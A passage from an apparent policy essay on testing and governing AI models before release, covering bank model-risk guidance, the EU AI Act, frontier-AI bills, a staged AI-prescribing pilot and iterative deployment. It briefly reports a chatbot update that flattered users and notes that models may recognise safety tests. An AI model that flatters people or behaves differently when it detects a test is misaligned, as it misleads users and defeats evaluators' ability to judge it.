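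2. People with low scores lack diligence. Bad working conditions or better offers elsewhere also make people leave, so even a perfect prediction wouldn't establish this.
3. Rejecting people with low scores improves recruitment. Nobody has compared this policy with an alternative.

The assessor would make the employer withdraw the second claim, including from the reasons it gives to applicants, and would not allow automatic rejection until there was evidence for the other two. In general, the response would depend on what the assessor finds:

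| The assessor's finding | What happens next |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | The institution rewords or withdraws it |
| The claim is clear but the evidence is too weak | The institution finds more evidence, narrows the use or waits |
| The evidence supports a limited use | The institution may use the model for that purpose only, and monitors it |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | The institution suspends the use and reconsiders past decisions |

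The last response is especially useful because it helps people the model has already harmed. In Michigan, it would have required the agency to reopen old fraud findings as soon as the agency had evidence against the rules.

The proposal leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment. Mukundan and colleagues correctly say that no single accuracy threshold can establish validity, but without one, a lenient assessor could accept weak evidence. They reduce this risk by asking assessors, where possible, to set the standard before testing. They also accept that a completed template does not by itself provide assurance, and that someone still has to find out whether validity cases lead to better decisions.

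### Guidance for American banks

On 17 April 2026, three American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It covers much of the standard above in general terms. The regulators recommend stating the model's purpose clearly, examining the test data critically, and comparing the model's output with what happened. They also recommend "effective challenge" by independent experts with enough standing to get things changed. The same principles apply to models that banks buy from suppliers.

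According to the regulators, validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use", but an urgent business need may justify using a model earlier. The bank should then consider the model's limitations more carefully, tell the people concerned, and choose controls such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. Limited use follows a successful test in the chatbot example, but a bank can limit a model's use in place of a test it hasn't finished, so a bank's use of a model doesn't prove that anyone has validated it.

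The guidance isn't enforceable, and a bank that ignores it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if a bank's poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance excludes generative AI, which includes chatbots, because the regulators consider it "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes AI agents and software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The bank's loan model would normally fall within SR 26-2, but its chatbot and a set of hand-written fraud rules like Michigan's would not. The regulators still expect a bank's general risk management to cover the excluded systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, says the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI. The bulletin also withdrew the agency's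 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The European Union has binding rules, but they don't apply yet. Its AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

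The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets duties for high-risk systems that include risk management, testing, data checks, human oversight and accuracy. Article 9 requires providers to test a system before it goes on the market, against measures and thresholds they set in advance. Article 10 requires them to state what they assume their data measure, which should help expose problems like Epic's use of billing codes. Article 27 requires lenders, before they first use a credit scoring system, to assess how it could affect people's rights.

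The Act comes closer to the seven requirements than SR 26-2 does, and a company that breaks its rules can be fined. But providers of credit scoring systems generally check their own compliance, so the Act doesn't guarantee an outside reviewer who can block a release.

The 2024 text also mostly exempted high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. If that exemption still applies under the new date, a lender could avoid the tests for a credit model by deploying it before December 2027, and deployment would legally substitute for validation.

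### Rules for the most advanced models

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such disclosures help outsiders judge how strict a developer's tests are, though they don't directly stop a release. The laws mainly address catastrophic risks, so they wouldn't cover a bank's chatbot that gave customers the wrong deadline.

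The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers give security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities, but gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finalised a framework for testing such models in August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without seeing the framework, outsiders couldn't know what passing its tests showed about a model.

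In December six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord behind this deadline is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had objected that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They want independent audits to be mandatory, and they want models examined more before internal use and before release.

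*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model meets safety standards set by the government |
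| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The model has approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

All three would give a reviewer the power to block a release, which the voluntary arrangements don't. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, partly because it would also require tests before internal use. They think its biggest problem is that most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Models can change a lot in less than 18 months. In October 2025, Anthropic argued that its models were unreliable at long, complex tasks, and that argument was out of date within about eight months.

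Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft bill of its own. Under it, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). That puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas under the MONITOR Act a model would need approval before release. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft.

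Mandatory tests also need reliable methods. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that a federal framework proposed by OpenAI depends on evaluation and audit methods that don't yet exist. This objection is serious for tests of catastrophic risks, which have no agreed pass mark and which models may recognise as tests. It is much weaker for tests of everyday products, such as the bank's, which needs only careful readers and ordinary statistics.

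### An AI that prescribes acne treatments

A release can also have stages in which people gradually check less of the model's work. Suppose a state approves a pilot in which an AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

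This design limits how many patients are involved and how much harm any one mistake can do. In the first stage, a doctor can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it. In the second, the patient may already have started the treatment, but the doctor can still tell them to stop.

If doctors find no bad prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 percent on the rate of bad prescriptions, at 95 percent confidence. After 500 patients without one, the bound is about 0.6 percent. Doctors should therefore find common faults early in the pilot, but a fault that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 39 percent chance of appearing among the first 500. The pilot will also include few patients from some groups. For example, some acne treatments are unsuitable during pregnancy, and if 2 percent of patients are pregnant, the first 500 will include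 only about 10 pregnant patients.

The value of the evidence also depends on how doctors check the AI's choices. A doctor who sees the AI's choice first may approve it too readily, especially after 80 good ones in a row, so for some patients, doctors could choose a treatment before seeing the AI's. Reaching the hundredth patient shouldn't be enough to loosen the oversight. A stopping rule would also set how many bad prescriptions end the stage or send the AI back for repair.

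### The case for releasing early

Even a careful developer will miss faults that appear only in use. Suppose the bank's chatbot has a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. After a full release, the fault would appear about once a week. To have a 95 percent chance of finding it beforehand, the bank would have to test 300,000 conversations, and reading them would take 10,000 hours.

OpenAI has made the best-known case for learning from real use, an approach it calls iterative deployment. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company argued that it can learn only so much in a laboratory, because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. It therefore releases models gradually, to larger and larger groups, and improves them as it learns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, added in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that gradual releases give people and governments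 time to understand the technology and adapt, which they wouldn't have if a much more powerful model appeared suddenly.

Delaying a release can also cause harm. By Waymo's figures, its cars avoid about 3.1 injury crashes for every million miles they drive in place of people, so a delay that prevented 10 million of those miles would have led to about 31 more injury crashes. Nobody could have been sure of this benefit before the cars had driven many miles, which supports OpenAI's argument that some evidence comes only from use.

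The bank can estimate whether staging is worth the delay. During the two weeks of staging, most customers still have the old chatbot, which fails to resolve about 5,700 questions that the new one would have resolved. Suppose that one update in ten has a hidden fault that causes 5 serious errors per 1,000 conversations, and that the bank would take four weeks to notice it after a full release. Staging then prevents about 200 serious errors per update on average. Staging is worth the delay if a serious error is at least 30 times as bad as an unresolved question, which seems likely when the error costs someone $50 or more and the unresolved question usually leads to a phone call. The case for staging would be weaker if such faults were much rarer or the bank could spot them within a day.

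Iterative deployment is compatible with the seven requirements, which include a gradual release. The disagreement is over how much evidence a developer needs before starting a release, and how many people should be exposed while the developer is still learning. If OpenAI had first released its flattering GPT-4o update to 1 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, the update would still have reached 5 million people. Starting with a small group also helps only if somebody measures the right thing, and the update's A/B test did not.

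There is also the ethical objection that the people who bear the risk of early release haven't agreed to take part in a test. Medical researchers normally need patients' consent, and in large trials an independent committee can often recommend stopping. In a statement of research priorities known as the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for real-world trials of how AI models affect mental health, with "cautious, graduated rollout, as in clinical trials", and for quick, broad screening for unknown risks before release.

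Learning from mistakes works only when people can notice and undo them. A developer can withdraw a chatbot that flatters people, but it can't take back a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) the public has already downloaded. No stopping rule would help then, so the tests before release have to be stricter. The same applies to any model whose first serious failure could be catastrophic.

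Altman wrote in 2023 that the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment could shift, in which case OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. Outsiders can hold a company to such a promise only if it states in advance what evidence would make it stop releasing models and who would judge that evidence.
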